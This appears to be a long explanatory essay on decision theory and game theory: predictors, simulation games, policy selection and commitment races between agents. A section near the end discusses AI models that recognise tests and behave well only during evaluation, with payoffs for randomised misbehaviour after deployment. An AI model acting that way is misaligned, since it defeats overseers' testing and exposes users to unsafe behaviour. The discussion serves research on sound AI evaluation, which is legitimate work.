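Drescher's agent is updateless, meaning it follows the policy that looked best before it learned certain facts, even after learning them. Such an agent would normally take one box even if it could see the million inside. But Drescher's agent is updateless only about what it observes. It has deduced the prediction by calculation, and it assigns probability 1 to anything it has deduced, whichever choice it is considering.

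### What the simulation costs

Suppose that the simulation costs c dollars and the predictor correctly foresees the agent's whole policy.

| Policy | Opaque box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box without simulating** | Full | 1,000,000 |
| **Simulate, then take one box whatever the result** | Full | 1,000,000 − c |
| **Take both boxes without simulating** | Empty | 1,000 |
| **Simulate, then make the best response** | Empty | 1,000 − c |

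An agent that would otherwise take one box loses 999,000 + c by simulating and responding. Of this loss, c is the cost of computing, and the other 999,000 is a strategic effect that a faster computer doesn't reduce.

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes either way, so the simulation lowers its payoff by only c. The blog post *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* describes an imaginary friend who has looked inside the opaque box and would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw. The agent already knows her advice, so it can follow it without the friend. Simulating the predictor puts the agent in the friend's position. Her advice is right whatever the box contains, but the predictor will leave the box empty if it knows the agent will follow that advice.

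As in the card game, the harm depends on the other side knowing what the agent can do. If the predictor wrongly believes that the agent can't simulate it and will take one box, the agent sees a full box, takes both and gets 1,001,000 − c. But if the predictor foresees the simulation with probability q, the agent expects 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q − c, which beats a sure million only if q is below (1,000 − c)/1,000,000. This is a poor gamble, because even if c is zero, q has to be below 0.1%.

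### Agents that search for proofs

The forum post makes the problem precise with two programs that search for mathematical proofs, and credits a formal model of the problem to Vladimir Slepnev. One program uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger, since one can use it to prove that PA is sound, meaning that everything provable in PA about whole numbers is true. PA is too weak to prove even that ZFC is free of contradictions (assuming that it is).

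The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take this action, I get this payoff". It first looks for a proof that some action pays 1,001,000, then 1,000,000, then 1,000, then 0, and takes the first action for which it finds one. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent will take only the opaque box.

In the first version, the agent uses ZFC but can search only proofs up to a certain length. The predictor uses PA and can search for as long as it needs.

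1. The agent's program is certain to finish, so the predictor can prove what it does by following the program step by step. Since PA is sound, the predictor can't prove anything false about it.
2. The agent can prove both of these facts in ZFC. It therefore has a proof that it takes one box if and only if the predictor can prove that it does. This proof is short, because the agent only has to show that the predictor's long proof would exist.
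3. It follows that taking one box pays 1,000,000.
4. The agent looks for a proof of 1,001,000 first but doesn't find one. If it proved that taking both boxes pays that much, it would take both, the predictor would prove this, and the payoff would be 1,000. ZFC would then contain a contradiction.
5. The agent takes one box, and the predictor, having proved that it will, fills it.

The second version swaps the axioms. The predictor now uses ZFC with a limit on length, while the agent uses PA and can search much longer proofs. (The post has the agent look through all proofs in PA, but such a search would never end. It has to stop at some length, which must be enough to cover a full run of the predictor.)

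1. The agent can prove what the prediction is by following the predictor's program to the end.
2. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes pays 1,001,000, and takes both. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both pays 1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and again takes both.
3. The predictor can prove in ZFC that one of these two cases must hold, and that the agent takes both boxes in either. It needs only a short proof, and it leaves the box empty.

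The first agent succeeds because it can prove that the prediction matches its choice without learning what the prediction is. The second agent learns the prediction and can then compare only the payoffs that are still possible.

A commenter on the post objects that the second agent can't prove its predictor's axioms are consistent, so the agent may be right to take both boxes. An agent with no grounds for trusting a predictor has no reason to give up $1,000. But the commenter finds it worrying that the agent can prove that taking one box pays nothing but can't prove that it pays $1 million.

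Even if the agent were certain that ZFC is sound, it could still run the predictor, see an empty box and take both boxes. abramdemski (2017) points out in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that the problem also arises for reasoners that learn to trust stronger axioms.

### Paying not to look

Simulating the predictor has the same effect as looking inside the opaque box. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a case in which experimenters will show the agent what is in the box unless it pays them a dollar. The predictor foresees both whether the agent will pay and which boxes it will take.

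An evidential decision theorist knows that it will take both boxes if it sees inside the opaque one, because its choice will then no longer be evidence about whether the million is there. It will therefore probably see an empty box unless it pays a dollar not to look. If it pays, it will take only the opaque box and probably find the million. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, it expects 989,999 dollars if it pays and 11,000 if it doesn't. It would pay up to 979,000 dollars not to look.

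This seems to contradict Good's theorem, which says that free information can't lower expected utility. Good's proof weights the payoff after each result by the probability of that result, and uses the same probabilities whether or not the agent looks. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* considers an agent that is nearly sure it will refuse to look and will take one box, and is therefore nearly sure that the box is full. Good's formula values looking at almost $1,001,000, as if the agent could look, see the million and take both boxes. But an agent that looks will almost certainly see an empty box. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the world doesn't react to the agent's learning. For an evidential reasoner, the decision to look is already evidence about what it will see.

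Skyrms repairs the proof by dividing the possibilities into hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's acts. The decision to look can't change what is in the box, so a causal reasoner assigns the same probability to the box being full whether or not the reasoner looks. It takes both boxes either way, so it doesn't expect looking to leave it worse off.

Maher (1990) showed in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* that causal reasoners can still have a reason to refuse free evidence. In a case adapted from Maher's, a psychologist who is right 80% of the time has predicted whether someone will look inside a white box. The psychologist has also placed a coin in a black box, heads up if the prediction was "look" and tails up otherwise. The person may bet that the coin is heads up, winning 50 cents or losing a dollar.

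If the person is undecided about looking, and so gives heads a probability of 50%, the bet has an expected loss of 25 cents. But someone who has looked in the white box will think heads is 80% likely, expect to gain 20 cents, and bet. Looking doesn't turn the coin over, so from the person's present point of view it only leads to a bad bet, and causal decision theory advises against it. Maher found that this never happens if the agent can control its future choices. The person could then look and still decline the bet.

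In both cases, the agent avoids evidence to prevent a later choice that it now thinks is bad. Isaacs and Levinstein are more critical of an agent that avoids evidence when no later choice depends on it. Their example is a prisoner whose captors have tossed a coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. If the prisoner sees red, he can pay a dollar to make the light red in any later round, whatever the coin showed. His captors then erase his memory. He sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

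If he is someone who doesn't pay, the red light makes torture 90% likely. If he is someone who pays, he may already have rigged the light, so it is weaker evidence of torture. Under evidential decision theory, he should therefore pay, even though paying has no effect on the torture. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this conclusion depends on a disputed view of how people should reason when they don't know what time it is. Under causal decision theory, he should keep his dollar.

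Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's theorem with the principle that a rational agent makes its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. The agent can do this without learning the answer. For example, someone betting on a coin toss could program a computer to choose heads or tails according to what the coin is made of, and never find out the material. Some of the available programs make the same bet whatever the coin is made of, so having the option to use a program can't hurt.

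In Newcomb's problem, the agent could instruct a machine to take only the opaque box, whether it is full or empty. Looking inside the box is harmful because it doesn't give the agent the same range of instructions. An agent that looks and then does what seems best will take both boxes in either case.

### Choosing a policy before thinking further

An agent without such a machine could try to bind itself to an instruction. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) presents policy selection, along with a new approach to "what if" reasoning about logical facts, as a promising direction. An agent that uses policy selection chooses a rule for responding to information instead of choosing each act separately.

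The version by abramdemski applies this to information that the agent computes. It uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent can run the inductor for n steps and proceeds as follows.

1. It runs the inductor for a much smaller number of steps, f(n). This could be the logarithm of n, which is about 20 for a million steps (using powers of two).
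2. With these rough probabilities, it chooses a policy. A policy is a program that receives the inductor's later probabilities and returns an action.
3. It runs the inductor for the full n steps.
4. It does what the policy prescribes, given the final probabilities.

Now suppose the predictor runs for fewer than n steps, but long enough to see which policy the agent chooses. The agent doesn't yet know the prediction when it chooses its policy, and it can still see that a policy of taking one box makes a full box likely. It therefore chooses to take one box whatever it computes later. The agent can still simulate the predictor afterward, but doing so now lowers its payoff by only c.

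The best policy depends on how the predictor responds. If it fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take one box, the agent can take both boxes almost one time in 20, which adds nearly 50 dollars to its average payoff. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, each percentage point of doubt costs the agent 10,000 dollars and earns it only 10, so the agent should always take one box.

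The same method works for an agent whose creator will run it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. Once it knows it exists, it has no reason to plant, so it must choose its policy before working out whether it exists. The method fails if the creator tells the agent from the start that it exists, because the agent then has no earlier stage at which to choose.

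In abramdemski's own words, policy selection is "just a dirty trick". It works only if f(n) is long enough to give the agent sensible beliefs but too short to reveal the prediction, and the theory includes no method for finding that length. Stuart Armstrong suggested in a comment that the agent could check for and settle such problems at the beginning. The reply was that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor for the agent to recognise them. The chosen policy is also fixed, so an agent that later thinks of a better one can switch only if the original policy allows it.

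*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* also describes Troll Bridge, a problem that the method probably doesn't solve. Staying on one side of a bridge pays 5 and crossing pays 10. But the agent occasionally tries a random policy to learn what would happen, and if it crosses because of one of these trials, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is 0.

Suppose the agent could prove that crossing yields 0. It would then cross only as an experiment, so crossing would yield 0. The agent can follow this argument, so it can prove that "crossing yields 0" is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing yields 0 and does not cross.

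An agent that stopped before finding this proof could have crossed and got 10. Choosing the policy earlier only postpones the problem, because f(n) keeps growing and the agent can eventually find the proof. The argument is a sketch that its author had not checked in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in a comment.

### Learning to decide early

An agent might also learn from experience to decide while the predictor can still follow its reasoning. Suppose it faces the same predictor many times. In each round, the predictor copies the agent's program and current state and tries to run them. If the agent starts a calculation too long for the predictor to follow, the predictor stops and leaves the box empty. The agent gets about 1,000 dollars in rounds when it simulates the predictor, and a million when it takes one box without a long calculation. It can learn to do the latter without knowing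 why it works.

Here the agent has to avoid simulating the predictor at all. Ignoring the result of the simulation isn't enough, because the predictor gives up as soon as the long calculation begins.

If the agent takes one box only to influence later predictions, and both sides know which round is the last, it has no reason to one-box in the last round, and therefore none in any earlier round. Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma fails in the same way. An agent with only one round could first practise on smaller versions of the problem. It might learn that deciding early is better, but if it learns this too late for the predictor to see, it can do no better than take both boxes.

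### Whether the problem is fair

No decision theory can do well in every possible problem, because a problem could reward only agents that choose the alphabetically first option. In the forum discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Chris Leong asks whether Drescher's problem is unfair in the same way. A common defence of Newcomb's problem is that the payoff depends only on what the agent decides, not how. But in Drescher's problem, the predictor may fail to predict an agent whose program is too complex, so how the agent decides seems to matter too.

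One commenter replies that a problem is fair if it captures something about the real world, and believes that Drescher distilled this one from a bargaining game. In that game, a human divides 10 dollars with an agent that can simulate the human, under the same rules as the demand game. The human asks for 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and ask for 1. Leong answers that real situations can be unfair. Leong also notes that in some games, being too rational gives the other players a reason to eliminate you.

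Another commenter had defined three equivalent classes of fair problems, but they involve idealised devices such as an oracle that can tell whether any program will halt. Drescher's problem concerns ordinary programs with limited time, so it doesn't fit any of these classes. A third commenter suggests imagining a long series of such problems in which the predictor can learn from the earlier ones. If the agent follows a consistent policy, the predictor will eventually learn it, whatever program produces it. The payoff then depends only on the policy, which makes the problem look fair.

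The charge of unfairness is therefore weak if the predictor can recognise an agent that simulates it and still takes one box. That agent loses only c, so the predictor is penalising taking both boxes, not the simulation. The charge is stronger against a predictor that leaves the box empty for every agent that simulates it. Even then, an agent that can choose what to compute can get the million by not running the simulation, but an agent with a fixed habit of simulating everything cannot.

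## Paying to simulate another agent

Drescher's agent loses by simulating its predictor because the predictor foresees the simulation. In some other games, both players gain if one can simulate the other. People are hard to simulate, but a program's code determines its behaviour, apart from any random numbers it draws, so anyone who has the code can run a copy before dealing with the program. Building a realistic test environment and studying the results still takes effort.

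*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) turns any two-player game into a "simulation game" by giving player 1 the extra option of paying c to learn player 2's move and then making the best response to it. Player 2 can't react to whether player 1 has simulated.

### Trust at different prices

In their main example, Alice has 100,000 dollars and could let an AI system from a company called Bobble invest it. Bobble can instruct the system to cooperate and share the profit, or to defect and steal the money. The table gives Alice's payoff, then Bobble's, in thousands of dollars. If Alice simulates the system, she trusts it when it will cooperate and walks out when it will defect.

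| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 25 − c, 25 | −c, 0 |

If Alice can't simulate, Bobble gains by defecting whenever she trusts it, so she walks out and both get 0. If she can simulate, Bobble has a reason to cooperate. But if Bobble always cooperated, Alice would trust it blindly to save the fee, and then Bobble would defect. So both have to randomise. Let s be the probability that Alice simulates instead of trusting blindly, and d the probability that Bobble defects.

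- Bobble gets 25 from cooperating and 150(1 − s) from defecting. These are equal when s = 5/6.
- Alice expects 25 − 125d from trusting blindly and 25(1 − d) − c from simulating. These are equal when d = c/100.

Alice's expected payoff is therefore 25 − 1.25c, which falls to 0 at a price of 20.

| Price of simulating | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice expects | Bobble expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
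| **1** | 5/6 of the time | 1% of the time | 23.75 | 25 |
| **7** | 5/6 of the time | 7% of the time | 16.25 | 25 |
| **19** | 5/6 of the time | 19% of the time | 1.25 | 25 |
| **Above 20** | never | often enough that Alice walks out | 0 | 0 |

A lower price makes Bobble defect less often, but it doesn't make Alice simulate more often. A probability of 5/6 keeps Bobble indifferent, and because Bobble doesn't pay the fee, that probability doesn't depend on the price. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Between a finite number of threshold prices, the simulator's strategy stays the same, while the simulated player's changes in proportion to the price. They also prove that if the simulator simulates only some of the time, the information must be worth exactly what it costs. Here, simulating saves Alice 100 with probability c/100, which is an expected saving of c.

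Even cheap simulation doesn't guarantee cooperation. At any positive price, there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble always defects and Alice walks out without simulating, because she already knows what Bobble will do. This equilibrium disappears only if someone pays Alice to simulate. She then always simulates, and Bobble always cooperates.

Bobble can lower the price by making its code easier to understand, but it gains nothing by lowering it further once the price is below 20. The price probably couldn't reach zero anyway. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone paid to analyse a program is tempted to do a careless job and keep the money.

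### When the simulator loses

Alice and Bobble both gain because only a lack of trust stands between them and a better outcome. Kovařík and colleagues define a "generalised trust game" as one in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium if player 2 could publicly commit to a move and player 1 then responded. They prove that in every such game, cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both than any equilibrium without it. (Player 1 may have several best responses to a move, and the proof requires player 2 to be indifferent between them.)

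In other games, this power to commit can hurt the simulator. For example:

| | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 goes up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 goes down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player 2 gets 1 more by going left, whatever player 1 does. Player 1 therefore goes down and gets 2. But if player 1 is sure to simulate, player 2 goes right, because player 1 will then go up and player 2 will get 2 instead of 1. Player 1's payoff falls from 2 to 1, even before subtracting any fee for the simulation.

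If simulating costs 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 simulates half the time and otherwise plays up, while player 2 plays right 90% of the time. Player 1 gets 0.9. The original equilibrium, in which player 1 gets 2, also remains. But a small subsidy for simulating removes the original equilibrium, because simulating then beats every other option. Player 1 collects the subsidy but is worse off than without the ability to simulate, even though simulating is optional.

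In Chicken, the effect depends on which equilibrium the drivers reach. A driver who always forecasts the other's move gets a payoff of only 1. But if forecasting lowers a driver's payoff by 0.3, there is an equilibrium in which the first driver forecasts 60% of the time and otherwise goes straight. The second driver can't count on the first to swerve, and so swerves 95% of the time. The first driver's average payoff is then 4.5.

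### When both players lose

Simulation can also destroy cooperation that would otherwise be safe. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, player 1 invites player 2 to start a business. If player 2 declines, both get 0. If player 2 accepts, the business earns 100 for each of them, and player 2 protects the money with a random four-letter password. Player 1 can then leave the money alone or try to steal it by guessing the password. A correct guess gives 200 to player 1 and −10 to player 2. A wrong guess sends player 1 to prison, for a payoff of −999.

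There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation player 1 doesn't guess, and each player gets 100. If player 1 can simulate player 2's choice of password at a cost c of less than 100, stealing pays 200 − c, which is more than 100. Player 2 foresees this and declines, so both get 0. Player 1 would like to promise not to simulate, but would gain by breaking the promise once the money is in the account.

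The result is slightly different if player 1 must pay for the simulation before learning whether player 2 has accepted. If player 2 accepts with probability a, player 1 expects 100a from not simulating and 200a − c from simulating. These are equal in equilibrium, so a = c/100. At a price of 30, player 2 accepts 30% of the time. Player 1 simulates 10/11 of the time, which leaves player 2 indifferent between accepting and declining. Player 1 averages 30 and player 2 averages 0, so both would still prefer a price above 100.

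Sometimes an intermediate price is best. Suppose Alice can walk out or trust Bob, who then chooses between a business like this one and a guessing game that he almost always wins. The guessing game transfers 150 from Alice to Bob unless she guesses his number, in which case he pays her 150. If she can't simulate, Bob chooses the guessing game, so she walks out. If simulating is free, she can win the guessing game and also steal from the business, so Bob walks out. But at a price of 101, simulating is too expensive for theft alone and still worthwhile as protection against the guessing game. Alice simulates a quarter of the time and Bob almost always chooses the business. She averages about 99 and he averages 75. (The paper has Bob choose the guessing game one time in 400, but its payoffs imply one time in 200.)

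Kovařík and colleagues prove that determining whether simulation will benefit both players is computationally hard in general, but easy for almost all games if the price of simulation is low enough.

### Programs that roll dice

So far, the simulator has learned the simulated program's exact move, even if the program chooses at random. This is unrealistic if the program gets its random numbers from a source the simulator can't copy. In the 2024 follow-up, Kovařík and colleagues let the simulator learn only the probability of each move.

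This undermines trust. In one version of the trust game, Alice and Bob each get 20 if she trusts Bob's robot and it cooperates. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses 100 and he gains 100. Simulating the robot costs Alice 2.

1. Alice will trust a robot that she knows will cooperate 99% of the time, so Bob has no reason to send one that always cooperates.
2. At 85%, trusting the robot earns her 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 100 = 2 on average, which just covers the fee.
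3. Once she has paid the fee, it no longer affects her decision. She will trust any robot that cooperates at least 83.3% of the time, so Bob sends one that cooperates exactly that often.
4. Trusting this robot earns her 0 on average, so simulating it loses her 2. She therefore doesn't simulate, Bob has no reason to cooperate, and she walks out.

If Alice could pay the same fee to foresee the robot's exact move, there would be an equilibrium in which she averaged 17.6 and Bob averaged 20. The same failure occurs in every game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before choosing its own.

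Alice does better if she can also trust the robot partially, without the robot knowing. Suppose partial trust gives each of them 10 if the robot cooperates, and gives Alice −25 and Bob 25 if it defects. If the robot cooperates less than 88.2% of the time, Alice prefers partial trust to full trust, and Bob loses more from that switch than he gains from the extra defections. So he mostly sends a robot that cooperates 88.2% of the time, and 8% of the time he sends one that always defects. Alice simulates 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially. On average, she gets 3.4 and Bob gets 17.2.

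Player 2 can also protect a secret by randomizing in a way the simulator can't predict. A simulator who learns only that player 2 picks every password with equal probability can't steal the money. Kovařík and colleagues use this to construct games in which simulation helps both players if it reveals only the probabilities, but not if it reveals the exact move.

### Agents that may be the simulation

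All these results assume that the simulated program behaves as it would in reality. A program that recognises a simulation can cooperate there and defect afterwards, which makes simulating it worthless. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a company that runs 1,000 tests on an AI coding assistant before deploying it. An assistant that wrote insecure code 1% of the time, regardless of the situation, would have less than one chance in 20,000 of passing every test, but one that could recognise the tests and write secure code during them would always pass.

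If the agent can't tell tests from reality, it has to treat them alike. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, include a decision problem that fits this case. Suppose an agent faces two tests and then deployment, and can't remember how many tests it has already taken. It gets 0 if it misbehaves in a test, 10 if it misbehaves after deployment and 1 if it behaves throughout. If it behaves with probability x each time, it expects

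x² × (x + 10(1 − x)) = 10x² − 9x³.

With two tests, the agent's average payoff is highest, at 1.83, when it behaves with probability x = 20/27, or about 74%. If it could recognise the tests, it would get 10. With nine or more tests, it does best by always behaving. An evaluator who saves money by running only two tests faces a 14% chance of deploying the agent and having it misbehave.

*Friend or Foe* (2025) summarises a 2024 model with a similar result. In that model, testing a forgetful AI enough times gives its user the best possible outcome, because a misaligned AI either slips up or behaves well to avoid detection.

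Two agents can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma when both may be in a simulation. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) let two agents watch a simulation of themselves before playing. The simulated agents also watch a simulation, and so on, with a fixed chance at each level that no further simulation is run. Any agent may therefore be simulated, however many simulations it has watched. If only the real agents could watch a simulation, they would know that they were real, and so defect.

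Let p be the probability that the device runs another simulation, and suppose that each agent cooperates unless it has seen a defection. With Halpern and Pass's payoffs, defecting gains an agent 2 if it is real, which has probability 1 − p. If it is simulated, the agents above it see the defection and defect too, so its payoff in reality falls from 3 to −3. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if 2(1 − p) ≤ 6p, or p ≥ 1/4. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

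A fixed limit on the number of simulations undermines this arrangement. If the device can run at most three simulations, an agent that has watched all three knows that it is real and defects. By backward induction, cooperation then fails at the earlier stages too, as in a repeated game with a known last round.

The simulations may also be hard to make convincing. Kovarik and colleagues think this is easy when a program only receives a list of numbers and returns a number, such as the size of a donation. If the program instead has to make the donation from its owner's online bank account, the simulation must include a replica of the bank's system.

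### When both players read each other's code

If two programs try to simulate each other, neither may ever finish. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) deals with this by giving each program the other's code and multiplying a player's payoff by (1 − δ)^t if the player's program takes t steps, as in Fortnow's later work with Santhanam. A player whose program never finishes gets 0.

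In Fortnow's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Both players can submit a program that works as follows.

1. It compares the other program's code with the code it expects.
2. If the code matches, it cooperates.
3. If not, it simulates the other program and makes the move that is worst for the other player, which in this game is always to defect.

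A player who submits this program gets 3(1 − δ)^t, where t is the number of steps the comparison takes, while a player who submits any other program gets at most 1. If δ is one in a trillion, a comparison of a million steps reduces each player's payoff by about 0.000003. Cooperation would fail only if the comparison took more than about 1.1 trillion steps, because defecting immediately would then earn more.

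Alice is tempted to trust Bobble without paying to simulate it, because Bobble can't see whether she has. In Fortnow's model, by contrast, a player can't save time by skipping the comparison and cooperating, because the other program would detect the change and defect.

Reading code also helps in a game where two players compete for 100 by naming the larger number. Without access to each other's code, their payoffs fall to 0. Fortnow's programs name 1 if they recognise each other. Otherwise, they simulate the opponent and name a number one higher than the opponent's. If both players submit these programs, each gets almost 50, and a player who switches to a different program gets nothing.

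Fortnow proves that when δ is small enough, players can come arbitrarily close to a wide range of outcomes in this way. Each outcome must give each player at least as much as they could get by responding to the other player's most damaging move. The game must also make it possible for each player to get more than that. Otherwise even a tiny penalty for time can rule out an outcome. In one of Fortnow's examples, player 1 can never get more than 1, and can get 1 immediately with one particular move. Player 1 has no reason to spend even a few steps reading player 2's code, so an outcome that depends on this check can't be an equilibrium.

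## How long to think before making a binding commitment

An agent that others can simulate or predict has to settle its policy while they can still respond to it, when the agent may know much less than it will later. Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment from decision theory, shows how waiting can leave an agent worse off. It usually involves a coin toss, but a digit of pi works equally well.

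The agent names a position far along in pi, so that nobody can have picked a digit they already know. If the digit is even, a predictor asks the agent for 100 dollars and offers nothing in return. If the digit is odd, the predictor gives the agent 1,000 dollars, but only if it expects the agent would have paid in the even case.

Before anyone computes the digit, each case has a probability of 1/2. If the predictor is reliable, a policy of paying is worth (1,000 − 100)/2 = 450 dollars on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. (The predictor doesn't have to be very reliable. Paying is the better policy as long as more than 55% of its predictions are right.)

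But an agent that has computed the digit and found it even gains nothing by paying, so it refuses if it acts on everything it knows. If it finds an odd digit, it is too late to promise that it would have paid. The reward depends on what it would have done after finding an even digit, and it would have refused, so it gets nothing whether the digit is even or odd.

An agent that would refuse once it knew the digit should therefore compute it early only if the knowledge is worth more than $450 elsewhere. If the agent has only a 1% chance of ever playing this game, the threshold falls to $4.50.

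The exception is an agent that can bind itself to pay before it computes the digit. It keeps the 450 and can then use the digit for anything else. An agent that needs the digit only for a television quiz could also compute it during the quiz and erase it afterwards. Both solutions require the agent to foresee which of the many facts it might compute will matter in which games, and usually it can't.

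### Why agents might race

A negotiator who works out the other side's commitment has a problem similar to the bet on pi. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents may rush to bind themselves before they have thought properly.

1. Some agents choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about.
2. Such an agent gives way to a commitment it knows about whenever resisting would cost it more, even if the other side made the commitment purely to exploit it.
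3. It also makes threats and extreme demands whenever it expects others to give way.
4. Each agent therefore gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. Thinking about the others is one way of learning this, so each has a reason to commit before it has thought much.
5. If two agents commit in ignorance of each other, their commitments may be incompatible, and neither can back down.

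The second step fails if reputation matters enough. Even an agent of this kind won't give its lunch money to a bully if it expects that to invite more bullying. Where the argument applies, all the agents would be better off if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early. Drivers in Chicken who can commit blind are in the same position.

Agents that only want to protect themselves can also come into conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they have 10 units to divide, and the second system has no use for more than 5.

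- The Nash solution gives each of them 5, because 5 × 5 is the largest possible product.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first system 6⅔ and the second 3⅓, which is two thirds of the most each could use.

If the first insists on 6⅔ and the second on 5, their demands add up to 11⅔, and each considers the other a bully. In Kokotajlo's story, they meet many years after making their commitments and end up in all-out war.

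Kokotajlo argues that the race to commit pushes agents to act before they are wise enough to choose a better commitment, so even a capable AI may make a bad one, though humans can already foresee the problem. People rarely fight this way, but they find it hard to bind themselves for life. A program could do so by changing its own code, and some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people are. Kokotajlo is not certain the problem is serious, but thinks the stakes justify working on it.

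### What "earlier" means

In a commitment race, which agent commits first depends on what each has computed about the other, not on calendar time. Suppose one company finishes a program in 2030, another finishes a rival program in 2040, and the two programs play Chicken. If the older program swerves because it predicts that the newer one will go straight, the newer program has in effect committed first. If neither program works out what the other will do, neither has in effect committed first, even though they were finished ten years apart.

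*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, includes a separate stage before bargaining in which each agent decides which credible commitments to make and when. If Alice then locks in a demand for 50% of a resource and Bob locks in 70%, bargaining ends and each does what they had planned for that case.

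### Learning first and deciding later

Martín Soto argues that agents face a general trade-off. Learning helps an agent choose well, but an agent that responds to what it learns lets others influence its choices. In Chicken, a driver who is known to watch the other driver faces this trade-off.

A driver can learn something about the other's move without watching, by guessing it or just thinking through the incentives. A nervous driver may therefore stop thinking and commit based on vague first impressions. If both drivers do this, each thinking that the other probably hasn't committed, they crash.

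Learning everything first and then deciding which information to use doesn't work, as Soto explains. The agent needs some procedure for making that decision. If the procedure depends on what the agent has learned, others can still influence the agent through it. If it doesn't, the agent has in effect chosen its policy without the information.

Adding exceptions to a commitment doesn't avoid the problem. An agent that commits to going straight with some exceptions has to work out what those exceptions are. It may then realise that some opponents will go straight whatever it does, and make an exception for them. Anyone who can predict this exception has a reason to become that kind of opponent.

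Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on decision theories for such problems, objects that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to each discovery as its earlier self would have wanted. He is right about the digit of pi, where the agent computes the digit and pays anyway. But the agent still has to judge its policies by the beliefs it held at some stage. Its beliefs after three seconds of thought may be badly wrong, and if it improves them before choosing a policy, it may learn something it would rather not have known. Policy selection has the same difficulty.

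Soto expects that most thinking is harmless, and that capable agents may learn to recognise which kinds are. But they may start with different beliefs and so disagree about which kinds are harmless. Soto puts the chance that most superintelligent AIs will come to agree on this at less than 50%. Competition may not produce agreement either. An agent that commits to aggression gains a lot against agents that give way but loses a lot against those that don't. An agent that always adapts avoids these fights, but exploiters may take most of what it has.

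### Which thinking is safe

A simple rule is for an agent to act on anything it computes, but to respond to observations by following the policy that looked best before it made them. An agent that follows this rule never has a reason to avoid thinking. It can still take one box in Newcomb's problem when it sees the million inside. It loses the game with the digit of pi, but a defender of the rule accepts this because such games seem rare.

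The line between computing and observing is not always clear, since someone who reads a digit of pi off a calculator does both. A more serious objection is that an agent following the rule yields to any commitment it can deduce, so opponents who don't follow the rule can exploit it. Drescher's agent followed the rule and lost the million.

Another view is that only computation about other bargainers is dangerous. An AI system that designs better cooling for its hardware learns nothing about what its opponents will do, so it could work on such problems for years before deciding what to commit to. If negotiating with its neighbours would teach it too much about more distant agents, it could leave negotiations with those agents to a successor that hasn't learned the same things. It could also adopt a sound general policy for bargaining before it thinks about any particular opponent.

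This would remove much of the pressure to hurry, if the agent can keep the subjects separate. That may be difficult, because it can't develop a sound policy without some game theory, and even elementary game theory gives it reason to expect that some opponents will commit to extreme demands.

### Whether capable agents would race

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose two players can divide 10 dollars, and one commits to getting 6 or leaving both with nothing. Yudkowsky considers 5 fair, so he would accept this demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 on average, so the player who made it gains nothing by committing. He would accept a demand for 9 with a probability just below 5/9.

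This response is much milder than war, but some deals still fail if the players disagree about what is fair. If the other player sincerely believes that 6 is fair, and so demands it, the deal fails about one time in six.

Wei Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. Dai doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. The solution might instead be that everyone tries to win the race as cleverly as possible, or some messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky agreed that a basic difficulty remains unresolved, and said the example shows what properties a solution should have.

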